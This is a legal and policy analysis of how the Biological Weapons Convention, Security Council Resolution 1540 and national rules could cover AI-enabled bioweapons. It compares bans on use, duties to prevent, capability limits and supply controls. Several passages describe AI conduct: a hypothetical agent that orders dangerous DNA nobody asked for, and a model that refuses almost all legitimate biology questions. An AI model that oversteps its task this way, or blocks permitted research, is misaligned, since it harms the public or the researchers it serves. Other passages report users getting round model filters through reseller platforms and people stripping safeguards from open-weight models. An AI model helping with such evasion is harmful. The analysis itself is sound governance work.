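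| A company's model helps a terrorist | No, because the treaty doesn't bind companies | Only if the law covers what the company did and knew | How far the company's home state must go to prevent such help |
| A terrorist uses AI alone | No, because the treaty doesn't bind individuals | Yes, if the state has carried out Article IV | Whether the law covers a person who has a design but no materials |

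A party to the BWC that designs a pathogen for hostile use breaks Article I, whether or not it uses AI. A violation is harder to establish when the state denies any hostile purpose. Article I allows protective work, so a government might design a dangerous variant to find out whether its vaccines would still work, but the resulting file could be just as useful for an attack. This problem is much older than AI, but good design tools could let a laboratory explore many more variants before it made anything an outsider might detect. A state outside the BWC would not break Article I, though it might still break the ban on using biological weapons if it released the agent in war.

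The convention is hardest to apply to the AI company. If a terrorist disguises a question as vaccine research and the company's model gives a useful answer, the company hasn't violated the convention, because only states can join it. Its home state hasn't transferred an agent to anyone, and Article III's ban on assistance doesn't cover help given to a terrorist. Even if a government deliberately ordered the company to give the advice, the wording of Article III would fit the case badly. However, Security Council Resolution 1540, which binds all states, forbids governments to support non-state actors who seek such weapons.

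That leaves national law, where the company's knowledge usually matters. The main American statute punishes people who *knowingly* develop or acquire an agent for use as a weapon, or who knowingly help a foreign state or an organisation to do so. A company deceived by a user would probably not have committed that offence. A victim might sue it for carelessness, but the BWC doesn't require states to allow such a claim.

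Whether the home state has failed in its own duty is more debatable. A lawyer could argue that a government that knows AI models can help a terrorist, and does nothing, has not taken the measures necessary to prevent biological weapons. The 2011 conference spoke of the value of national measures to prevent "anyone" from developing them. A government would answer that "necessary" leaves the choice of measures to each state, and that the parties have never agreed that Article IV requires tests or restrictions for AI models. At present the government has the stronger argument. Its position may weaken, because OpenAI and Anthropic already treat their best models as able to help people with little training make known weapons, and a government can't easily claim it didn't know about a danger that companies in its own country have made public.

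AI changes little about the legal position of a terrorist who works alone. The BWC places no obligations on the terrorist, but it requires each state party to make the conduct a crime and try to stop it. A state that never passed such a law is in breach of Article IV, and its prosecutors have to rely on other offences. The Geneva Protocol does not help because it concerns war. Someone with a pathogen and a plan to release it is an obvious target for prosecution. The law is less certain at the digital stage, when having only a file and a chat history may amount to an attempt in one country and no offence in another.

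### Would a new ban be redundant?

A sceptic could reasonably ask why AI needs a special rule, since 189 states have already renounced biological weapons however they make them, and states don't negotiate a separate ban for each laboratory instrument. Three weeks before Amodei's speech, Lewis called proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons disconnected from reality. He argues that AI makes sophisticated weapons easier to design but no easier to control once released, and that governments should ask what they need to *add* to agreements such as the BWC.

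The BWC's record strengthens the objection. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that the United States has accused Russia and North Korea of violating the treaty, and that Russia has accused the United States. All three are parties, so if any of these accusations is true, the violator broke an absolute promise, and a second promise about AI would hardly have stopped it. The BWC's best-known weakness is its lack of a formal system for checking compliance, as Lentzos (2025) wrote in *Statement on Biological Weapons* for a committee of the UN General Assembly. When the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, addressed the parties on 7 December 2026, he criticised institutions more than definitions, warning that technology was outpacing "the institutional capacity to govern it", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

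Governments faced a similar question in 2016, when Russia proposed a separate convention against chemical and biological terrorism, although the BWC and Resolution 1540 already covered much of the same ground.

The strength of the objection depends on which reported wording a new ban followed. Under the wording in Stanciuc's account, states would promise not to *use* AI for biological weapons, which would add almost nothing for the BWC's 189 parties. If states instead promised not to *let* AI build such weapons, as Borenstein and Peltz report, the ban could add more, because the BWC deals with other people's conduct only in the general terms of Article IV, and a new agreement could make that duty specific.

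Supporters could also argue that a ban would clarify the law. It could state that designing an agent for hostile purposes counts as development even before anyone makes the agent, which would deprive a suspected state of one excuse. This would be a small benefit, and a Review Conference could achieve it in one sentence if the parties could agree.

The need to regulate companies is a much better reason for a new agreement. The agreement could specify what Article IV leaves open, for instance by requiring each government to make developers test their models for biological dangers and restrict the most dangerous kinds of help. Governments would still be responsible for regulating companies, but they could no longer claim that a general law against biological weapons was enough. An agreement could also forbid states to assist terrorists with AI, since Article III's list of those whom states may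 not assist leaves terrorists out. This would add less, because Resolution 1540 already partly fills that gap.

The weakest argument for a new treaty is that it would reach states outside the BWC. Only eight remain outside, and a new treaty would bind them only if they joined. Some might accept a narrow promise about AI more easily than the whole convention, but AI does not remove their reasons for staying out for fifty years.

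Opponents can reply that a separate ban might weaken the BWC. If states say they need a new rule to forbid AI-enabled weapons, a state accused of having made one earlier could argue that the BWC had not forbidden it. States could then make the same argument about the next technology that no treaty mentions. The parties faced this problem in 1996, when Iran proposed adding the word "use" to the treaty. An amendment might have suggested that use had been lawful under the BWC until then. The conference instead declared that the BWC already prohibited use.

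Careful drafting can reduce the danger. The BWC itself supplemented an earlier treaty, the Geneva Protocol, and its drafters included an article stating that nothing in the new text would limit obligations under the Protocol. An agreement on AI could likewise affirm that Article I already covers weapons made with AI, then add only duties that the BWC lacks. A bare promise not to use AI for biological weapons would add very little and would invite the damaging argument that the BWC does not already cover such weapons. Detailed rules on what governments must require of AI developers would be safer, because nobody claims that the BWC already contains them.

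## What a ban on AI-enabled bioweapons would have to cover

Amodei did not tell the Security Council what a ban on AI-enabled bioweapons would cover, so the four versions analysed here are only possible meanings of the idea. A ban on use would apply to anyone who uses AI for weapons work, and a duty to prevent would apply to AI developers. A capability limit would restrict the models, and supply controls would apply to those who provide biological data or make DNA to order.

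### Four possible bans

A ban on use would prohibit any state, organisation or person from using an AI system with the intention of developing a biological weapon. It would bind states directly and everyone else through national criminal law. A prosecutor would have to prove that the accused used AI in their work and intended that work to lead to a biological weapon.

Lawyers use "intention" in two senses. In the strict sense, people intend only what they are trying to bring about, but in the looser sense they also intend what they know is practically certain to follow. A programmer might build a pathogen-design tool for a client, knowing that the client runs a weapons programme but caring only about the fee. A ban that used the strict sense might not cover this programmer, so the drafters would have to specify that knowledge is enough. Even then, the ban would not cover someone who should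 have been suspicious but wasn't.

A ban on use would add little to the Biological Weapons Convention, except to make clear that the offence can begin with a design on a computer. A separate AI offence might be harder to prove than an ordinary weapons offence, because the prosecutor would need evidence of the AI's role as well as of a weapon.

A duty to prevent would require anyone who develops or supplies an AI system to take reasonable measures against its use for biological weapons. The legal test would be negligence, which means failing to take the care that a sensible person in the same position would have taken. A regulator would have to show that the developer could foresee the danger and failed to take a reasonable precaution, but not that the developer wanted a weapon to exist. A victim suing for damages would also have to show that this failure contributed to the harm.

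In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the negligence test as a formula. A party should take a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a better safety filter costs $5 million and an engineered outbreak would cost $100 billion. A developer who leaves the filter out is negligent if it would lower the chance of the outbreak by one in 10,000, which saves $10 million on average, but not if it would lower the chance by one in 100,000, which saves only $1 million. Nobody can yet estimate the risk well enough to choose between those two figures. An agreement would therefore do better to name the precautions than to leave a court to decide, after an outbreak, what had been reasonable. Listing them would also make the obligations in the BWC's Article IV more specific.

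Under a capability limit, nobody could build a model above a set level of biological capability without a licence, whatever their intentions or precautions. A milder form would restrict only the release of such models. The limit would apply to companies, universities and any governments that accepted it. Proving a violation would require only a measurement of the model's capability. This version of the ban would add the most to existing law, since the BWC probably doesn't cover AI models.

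Two of the Council's briefers have supported something like a capability limit. Stanciuc reports that at the same meeting Bengio called for frontier AI to be licensed. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) summarises an essay on AI policy that Amodei had published in June. The essay proposed outside testing of models above a certain amount of computing power. Governments could then block a model or reverse its release if independent assessors found an unacceptable risk in any of four areas, including biological weapons. The essay shows that Amodei was willing to support a capability limit at home, but it doesn't show that Amodei's September example meant one.

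The limit would be difficult to define. Computing power is easy to measure but reveals little about a model's ability in biology. Test scores measure the danger more directly, though a model can do well on questions without being much use in a laboratory. A trial of uplift would be the most direct measure, and a law could in theory set the limit at a doubling of novices' success. But the trial by Hong and colleagues was so small that, as a legal test, it would have failed to detect a model at that limit almost two times in three.

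Supply controls cover what goes into a model and what someone later does with its answers. Holders of hazardous biological data would have to check who wanted it for training, and companies that make DNA would have to check both the order and the customer. The rules could also cover contract laboratories and makers of benchtop DNA printers. An inspector would only need to prove that a supplier had skipped a required check. The BWC already forbids states to transfer the means of making a weapon, but it sets no procedure for suppliers to identify dangerous customers. DNA checks would also work the same way whichever model a buyer used, or if the buyer used none, which is an advantage, though one could fairly object that such a rule is hardly a ban on AI.

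### Six hard cases

Almost any wording would cover a terrorist who asks a chatbot for a weapon. Drafting would be harder for cases in which the work is lawful, the purpose is hidden or nobody chose the result. The table applies the plainest form of each version to six of these cases. Hazard testing here means an AI company testing how much its own model could help with a weapon.

| Case | Ban on use | Duty to prevent | Capability limit | Supply controls |
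|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine research on a dangerous virus | Lawful | Lawful, though the developer may refuse to help | Disputed: the research is lawful, but the best model may be out of reach | Lawful after a check on the customer |
| An AI laboratory's own hazard testing | Lawful if the ban depends on purpose | Compulsory | Disputed: a model may pass the limit before anyone can test it | Lawful with permission to hold the data |
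| An open-weight model that others later alter | Binds whoever misuses it, not whoever released it | Disputed: what should the releaser have foreseen? | Disputed: which version should count? | No effect on the released model, but DNA orders still face checks |
| A university's specialised design tool | Lawful | Disputed: is a university a developer? | Disputed: how does the limit measure capability? | The university may need permission for its data |
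| A state biodefence programme | Disputed: is the purpose really protective? | Little effect if the state builds its own model | Disputed: would states exempt themselves? | Little effect if the state makes its own DNA |
| An agent that takes a harmful step nobody requested | No effect, because nobody intended a weapon | Disputed: could the developer have foreseen it? | Restricts the model, not the step | The supplier must check the order, whoever placed it |

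Vaccine research complicates a ban because it can require the same work as making a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A ban on use would allow such research as long as its purpose was peaceful. A capability limit would also leave the research lawful, but it could take away the scientist's best tool, so drafters would need an exemption. The terms in OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* are a possible model. They restrict customers to approved and institutionally authorised work, including the development of vaccines and treatments. An exemption like this would make the limit depend on the purpose of the work, but someone would check that purpose when granting access instead of guessing it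 from each question.

A ban that covered every request for a dangerous design would criminalize hazard testers, such as Anthropic's science fellows. Banning only requests made for a weapons purpose would avoid this. A limit on *building* models is harder to fix, because a developer may learn how capable a model is only after training it. If a bad test result were automatically a violation, developers would have a strong reason not to test. The law could instead require a developer to stop, report the result and keep the model from the public until someone had reviewed it.

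A legal limit also could not rely on developers to assess their own models. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which examines Anthropic's chemical and biological assessment of Mythos 5.1, criticises the company for disclosing no outside assessment of those risks, although it gave outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess some other risks. This criticism matters more when the results are uncertain. Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 for such weapons, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A company can respond to such doubt with caution, but a law that penalises developers for exceeding a limit needs a person or body with authority to decide whether a model has exceeded it.

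With open-weight models, the argument is about whether developers are responsible for what strangers do. Developers know that users remove safeguards from downloaded models, so they can hardly call the resulting misuse unforeseeable, though they can reasonably say that they released a safe model and somebody else made it dangerous. A better defence is that no reasonable precaution would have prevented the misuse, but whether that holds depends on what the developer tried. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it deliberately retrained a version to be as dangerous in biology as it could make it, then measured the result. A capability limit could require the same test and apply to the altered version's score. This is sensible because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

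Making the person who altered the model responsible would only partly solve the problem. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes far less. An agreement that copied this rule would exempt many people who alter models from the duty to prevent, although a ban on use would still cover any who wanted a weapon.

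The university's design tool is awkward for the opposite reason. It may be powerful in one field but small by commercial standards. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A lower threshold for biological models would cover more university tools, but also a lot of harmless work on proteins.

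The line between specialised tools and general models is also becoming less useful. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 85.1% on designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common step in drug discovery. A law that covered only specialised tools would miss Mythos, and one that covered only the largest general models would miss the university. Drafters could avoid both mistakes by basing the limit on what a model can do, if they had a test that everyone trusted. A university with a dozen researchers couldn't match a large company's precautions, so a duty to prevent would have to be lighter for it, or a public body would have to do the testing.

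In state biodefence, researchers' sincere accounts of their work may reveal little about its purpose. Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that made biological weapons, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Investigators could have questioned many of them and found no intention to make a weapon. In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. The application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Similar research could help develop a vaccine, and Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm.

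A capability limit would avoid the question of purpose, but governments would probably exempt their own defence work, as they have in existing AI laws. The agreement would then regulate companies but not the organisations best able to turn a design into a weapon. A ban on use would most clearly bind the state itself, but violations would be hardest to prove.

When an AI agent acts on its own, there is no human purpose to examine. Suppose a company told an agent to improve a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and the agent ordered DNA that would make the virus dangerous. A ban on use would not apply, because neither the company nor the developer intended a weapon, and courts don't treat software as capable of criminal intent. Under a duty to prevent, lawyers would argue about whether the harm was foreseeable. After the break-ins of summer 2026, it would be hard to claim that nobody could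 have imagined an agent doing harm it wasn't asked to do. The company might also have been careless to let the agent place orders without supervision. A DNA supplier could avoid this argument by checking the order before filling it.

### Which parts already exist

European law comes closest to a duty to prevent. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers who sign must assess whether a model could make biological attacks easier or worse, among other dangers. They must set risk levels in advance, test the model, usually bring in independent evaluators, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of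 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code therefore contains a kind of capability limit, but each company sets its own. The Act also has gaps in the hard cases. It excludes models made solely for scientific research and systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a tool that only designs proteins would probably not count as general-purpose.

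California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model will give expert-level help with a biological weapon and so contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must report serious incidents to the state, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

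SB 53 addresses two problems that an international agreement would also face. It excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, which is a rough legal test for uplift. It also covers certain serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, so an AI agent's act can fall under the law even if nobody requested or intended it. But the law does not specify which safeguards developers must use or limit models' biological capabilities, and it exempts lawful activity by the federal government.

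Rules on DNA orders are useful enough that they should be more consistent. Many suppliers voluntarily check each order against a database of dangerous sequences and investigate the customer if they find a match. In 2024 the White House science office introduced a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened orders. This put pressure on suppliers but did not directly bind them, and privately funded buyers could still use suppliers that didn't screen. An executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025 as part of a biotechnology law.

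Controls on training data are even less developed. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the data for its genome model Evo 2. It did this voluntarily, and the omission doesn't stop another group from adding such data later. Much of the relevant material is already in public databases, so a new rule could have more effect on dangerous results that haven't been published yet.

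The strictest restrictions on models in use are the companies' own. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Everybody can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor their use. A limit on building models would treat Fable and Mythos alike, but a limit on release could allow Fable and require a licence for Mythos, which is close to what Anthropic does by choice.

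Governments have also begun to restrict individual models. Anthropic had to make Mythos 5 unavailable while US export controls applied to it, then restored access for a group of American organisations with the government's approval. Export controls can stop a company from supplying a model abroad, but they were not written to limit biological capability, and other countries do not have to follow them.

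Company safeguards have had some success. In the bird flu case that Anthropic describes, a researcher in a region the company doesn't serve exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting the virus to mammals. Filters on stronger models confined the work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. The chikungunya case was less reassuring, because the researchers reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. After Anthropic banned the accounts linked to the platform, its operator returned within days and later used more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse.

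Filters also let through much work that looks harmless. In about an hour, one customer of a reseller used Opus 5 to write a complete grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The filters allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. In two other cases, researchers worked on venoms and toxins with little interruption, because Anthropic had designed the filters mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells access through such a programme, but its cases support the conclusion fairly well.

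### Capability limits against medicine and open science

One argument for a capability limit is that it can apply before anyone has been hurt and doesn't require a regulator to prove intent. A ban on use requires proof of a purpose that a competent weapons programme will hide, perhaps even from its own staff. Negligence law mostly applies after the harm is done, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

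A filter that looks for a very rare intention will stop mostly innocent people. Suppose that out of a million people who ask a model about biology, ten want a weapon. A filter that catches 99% of those ten and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else would stop about 10,000 innocent people along with the ten, so only about one stopped user in a thousand would be dangerous. The figures are invented, but even a much better filter would have this problem. A government couldn't treat being stopped as evidence of guilt, and a company that wanted fewer false alarms would have to accept a greater chance of missing somebody dangerous.

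Fable 5 shows the drawback of choosing caution. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, and Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A user who asked about a laboratory result or a school biology topic could be sent to a weaker model. In August, Anthropic retrained the filters and cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. The model still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, so the people with most to gain from the model were among the last to get full use of it.

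*Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a blog post, objects that an imagined catastrophe doesn't justify restrictions without empirical evidence. The objection is stronger for novices than for trained biologists, and evidence from an actual outbreak would come too late. The post also argues that Chinese models would reduce any restriction to a delay of less than a year. If so, a limit in one country would achieve much less than its supporters hope, and the platform that redirected refused questions suggests the same. But this argument also favours an agreement that includes China. Even a delay of some months could be worthwhile if DNA suppliers used it to improve their checks.

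Limits on releasing biological models would hamper open science, and exemptions couldn't fully prevent this. Researchers who can download a model can repeat one another's results, study the model's errors and adapt it to a disease that no company considers profitable. They have less freedom with a licence to use a company's model on the company's computers. Supporters of a limit can answer that most biological models would fall well below any sensible threshold, and that the few above it would be the most dangerous to release irreversibly. This answer is convincing only if the threshold stays high. Regulators would be tempted to keep lowering it if they feared blame for an outbreak and got no credit for a drug discovered sooner.

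A limit on release is much easier to defend than a limit on building. A ban on building would keep the strongest models from both vaccine developers and weapon makers, while a release limit with licensed access could still let vaccine developers use them. Somebody would still have to decide who was a legitimate scientist. In a 30-day search of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If licences depended on nationality, an agreement would shut out those civilian scientists along with the few whose work was worrying, and their governments would have little reason to sign it.

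## What the Security Council could adopt, and whom it would bind

A ban on AI-enabled bioweapons could take several legal forms, from a nonbinding statement to a resolution that binds every UN member. The form determines which governments have to agree to the ban, which have to obey it, and how others can respond to a breach.

### How the Council makes binding decisions

A substantive resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no vote against it from a permanent member. A permanent member can let a text pass without supporting it by abstaining. Procedural decisions, such as adding a topic to the agenda, also need nine votes but can't be vetoed, so a permanent member could block a resolution regulating AI but couldn't alone stop the Council from discussing it.

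Article 25 of the UN Charter makes the Council's decisions binding, but much of a resolution is only advice. To tell the two apart, lawyers look first at the verb. "Decides that states shall" usually creates a duty, whereas "calls upon" and "urges" usually introduce a recommendation.

The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the Charter, which lets it impose sanctions or authorise force once it determines under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists. A resolution can invoke Chapter VII without doing either. Brazil and Algeria argued in 2004 that Article 25 was enough to make a resolution binding, and the International Court of Justice had taken a similar view in 1971. Spain replied that citing Chapter VII would leave no doubt that the text was binding and would send a strong political message.

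The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* lists what AI in general means for Article 39, the first step under Chapter VII, among the questions that remain underdeveloped. Biological weapons are an easier case because the Council has already affirmed that their proliferation threatens international peace. A new resolution could rely on that finding and wouldn't have to call AI itself a threat.

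The Council has three main options. The weakest is a presidential statement. It needs the widest agreement because the president reads it out on behalf of all fifteen members, and any one of them can block it. Presidential statements aren't used to create legal duties, so a state that ignored one would face only criticism.

A non-binding resolution carries similar legal weight but can pass even if some members have doubts. In 2016, fourteen Council members voted for a resolution urging states not to test nuclear weapons, and Egypt abstained. A similar resolution could affirm that the BWC covers weapons made with AI and recommend that governments have AI models tested.

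A Chapter VII resolution containing decisions would bind all 193 UN members whether or not they agreed, including the eight states outside the BWC. It would affect AI companies mainly through national law. If a state disobeyed, the Council could impose sanctions, but that would normally take another resolution, which a permanent member could veto.

A resolution that only restates existing law can also fail. In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed one affirming the Outer Space Treaty's ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it.

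### Resolution 1540

The closest precedent for a binding ban is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), which the Council adopted under Chapter VII on 28 April 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. Of the three paragraphs that contain its main duties, the first forbids states to give "any form of support" to non-state actors who try to obtain or use such weapons. The second requires states to adopt and enforce laws against making, acquiring, possessing, developing, moving or using these weapons. Those laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing.

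The third paragraph requires states to control the ingredients, which the resolution calls related materials, by accounting for them, securing them, policing borders and regulating exports, with penalties for violations. Two other binding paragraphs set up a committee and state that the resolution does not alter the BWC or the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The remaining paragraphs are mostly encouragement, such as calls for states to draw up lists of controlled items and to inform industry of its obligations.

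The committee consists of all the Council's members. It collects states' reports on what they have done and matches those that need help with those that offer it. A group of experts supports it. It isn't a court and can't punish anyone. The Council created it for two years and has kept renewing it, most recently through Resolution 2663, which was adopted unanimously in 2022 and extends its mandate until 30 November 2032. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022), the British and American delegates complained that one member had blocked a stronger mandate, while Russia's delegate credited the renewal to the flexibility of all the members.

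That dispute has continued. According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), the committee still had no chair in mid-March and had only six of its nine experts. The United States wants the experts to work with less supervision, while Russia wants them under the committee's strict direction. Currently, a proposal from the experts goes ahead only if no committee member objects. The committee nevertheless took part in 26 outreach events in 2025, and UNODA (2026) reports that it has published its first voluntary reference guide on export controls.

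The reporting record is good, but little happens when a state doesn't cooperate. The resolution called for first reports within six months. By 2026, 185 states had sent one, but eight still had not. Reports contain only what governments say they have done, and passing a law may do little to stop a determined group.

### Whether the resolution already covers AI

Resolution 1540 doesn't mention AI, but its first two duties are broad enough to cover some uses of it. A government that gave a terrorist group access to a model for weapons work would be providing support, which the first duty forbids. The second requires national law to prohibit terrorists from developing a pathogen as a weapon, with or without a chatbot's help.

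The second duty also covers AI companies, because the resolution defines a non-state actor as any individual or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority. States must therefore forbid private companies from helping to make a biological weapon. But the resolution doesn't specify what a company must have known, so a government could reasonably punish only deliberate help and exempt a developer whose model helped a user who hid their purpose.

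It is less clear whether a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, count as related materials. The definition covers material, equipment or technology that "could be used" to design, develop, produce or use one of the weapons, and that also falls under a relevant treaty or multilateral arrangement or appears on a national control list. A capable model could easily meet the first condition, since it expressly includes design, but the second is harder to meet.

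The most relevant arrangement is the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological items. Its lists include pathogens, equipment, and certain technology and software. But export controllers usually define technology as specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, and a general-purpose model doesn't fit that definition well. The group also exempts information in the public domain, so a developer could argue that weights anyone can download are exempt.

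A state could put models on its own list, which would bring them within the definition at least for that state, but it has no duty to do so. The WTO explains in a guide to export rules that neither the resolution nor the committee requires any particular list, and that each country chooses its own. One government could therefore treat a model as a related material while another treated it as ordinary software. The temporary American export controls on Mythos 5 don't settle whether models are related materials, because a government can restrict a product's export without adding it to a general list.

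AI services are even harder to fit under the resolution. When someone abroad uses a model over the internet, the weights stay on the company's computers and only the answer crosses the border. If the answer contains controlled technical information, the company may have exported it, but most useful advice isn't on a control list. The resolution does mention services, but only those connected with exports, such as financing and transport.

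Nicolini argues in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that Resolution 1540 doesn't account for intangible, dual-use AI technologies. That is right in practice but slightly overstates the gap in the text, because "technology" can be intangible and the ban on assistance doesn't depend on a physical object. The gap arises because the duty to control ingredients depends on lists, and few lists were written with AI models in mind.

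### How the Council could add AI models

The Council could fill this gap without a new system. In Resolution 1540 it expressed its intention to take "further decisions" where necessary, so it could adopt a short supplementary resolution under Chapter VII. No such draft is public, but one that would do the job could have three provisions:

- The definition of related materials would include AI models, their weights and remote access to them, if a national authority found that a model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon.
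- States would have to make developers test models for that ability before release, protect the weights of dangerous models from theft, and check users before giving them access to the most hazardous functions.
- The Council would affirm that Article I of the BWC already forbids weapons made with AI.

The second provision would matter most, because changing the definition alone would apply rules written for physical goods to computer files. It makes sense to secure a model's weights in storage, as a laboratory secures a pathogen, but a government can't keep track of every downloaded copy. The supplement would therefore have to deal with open-weight models before their release.

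Someone would still have to decide which models the resolution covered. If each state had its own authority to decide this, a developer might move to the country with the most lenient one. A common list kept by the 1540 Committee would be more consistent, but the committee works by consensus, so any member could keep its own companies' models off the list. The committee would need experts in AI as well as in weapons, and it has had trouble filling its existing posts.

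A list of models would also not identify dangerous customers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article about applying Resolution 1540 to AI, suggests that some characteristics of AI would make the end user a more prominent risk factor. South Africa made a similar point about physical goods in 2004, when its delegate predicted that terrorists would buy through front companies. Knowing a buyer's real intentions would matter more than whether the item was on a list, and would depend on governments sharing intelligence.

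### The objection that the Council was making law

Many governments shared the aim of Resolution 1540 but disliked its method. The Council was requiring all states to pass laws on a general subject, with no end date, whereas a treaty binds only the states that choose to join it. The Council had done something similar once before, in its resolution on terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

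At the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), six days before the vote, India, which was not on the Council, objected that the Council was assuming "new and wider powers of legislation" and upsetting its balance with the General Assembly. Since the Council would both define the rules and monitor compliance, India's delegate asked who would monitor the monitors. Pakistan, then an elected member, doubted that the Council could impose obligations that national legislatures had not freely accepted, and said that five states with nuclear weapons and vetoes were poorly placed to supervise everyone else. Algeria agreed that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but accepted the resolution as an exception because the threat was urgent and the law had a gap.

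The sponsors relied on the same two reasons. Britain argued that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority, and that nobody knew how long a treaty would take or whether states would agree on one. France replied that the Council was only setting goals and that each state would choose its own penalties and regulations. Singapore granted that a treaty would be ideal but said there wasn't time. Spain accepted that the Council was legislating for the whole world and concluded that it should consult widely and preferably act by consensus.

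The sponsors also made concessions. They extended the committee's life from six months to two years to give states longer to comply. They agreed to China's request to remove a reference to intercepting shipments, and to Pakistan's request to group the binding paragraphs together. Several delegations feared that powerful states would use Chapter VII as an excuse for force. Britain assured them that any enforcement would need a new Council decision, and Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) likewise concluded that the resolution did not authorise force. All fifteen members voted in favour, though Pakistan said after the vote that the Council still "cannot legislate for the world", according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004).

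The best criticism came from New Zealand, which supported the resolution as a stopgap but warned that a Council resolution was a poor basis for a full system of verification, and asked states to begin work on a treaty. More than twenty years later, it is still in force and no comprehensive treaty has replaced it. A quick resolution on AI, intended to be followed by a proper treaty, would probably last too.

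The objection would apply somewhat differently to AI. In 2004 nearly every state had to pass new laws, including many with no weapons to control. Duties on developers of frontier models would fall mostly on a few countries. The United States and China would have the most to regulate, and both have vetoes, so the charge of imposing a burden on others would be weaker if they were mainly binding themselves. But restrictions on access to the models would affect every other country. India complained in 2004 that export controls had often denied technology to responsible countries, and a rule that kept Indian biologists from using the best models would revive that complaint.

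The case for urgency is also weaker than it was in 2004, when Britain could point to the sarin attack on the Tokyo metro and the anthrax letters in the United States. There is no known attack with a biological weapon made with AI. Supporters can answer that the Council's job is to prevent such an attack. This answer better supports a narrow supplement to Resolution 1540, whose aims states have accepted for two decades, than a new system of AI regulation.

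### The one complaint under Article VI

The Council also has a role under Article VI of the BWC, which allows a party that finds another in breach to lodge a complaint with the Council, including all possible evidence. The article also commits all parties to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but no party used it in the treaty's first 47 years in force.

Russia did so in October 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories that had received American support. Both governments denied it and described the laboratories as public health facilities. BWC parties had already discussed the allegations at a special meeting in Geneva that September, without reaching agreement. Russia then submitted a draft resolution to create a commission of all fifteen Council members to investigate the claims and report by the end of November.

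The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China voted in favour. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and all ten elected members abstained.

The draft was seven votes short and would have failed even without a veto. The elected members weren't willing to start an investigation based on the case Russia had presented. The UAE Mission to the UN said it abstained because there was no precedent. It wanted broad agreement on what should trigger an investigation under Article VI and how the Council should conduct one. That is a sensible request, because the treaty sets no standard of evidence and doesn't specify who should investigate. Until the Council agrees on such rules, its members will also argue about procedure each time a state files a complaint.

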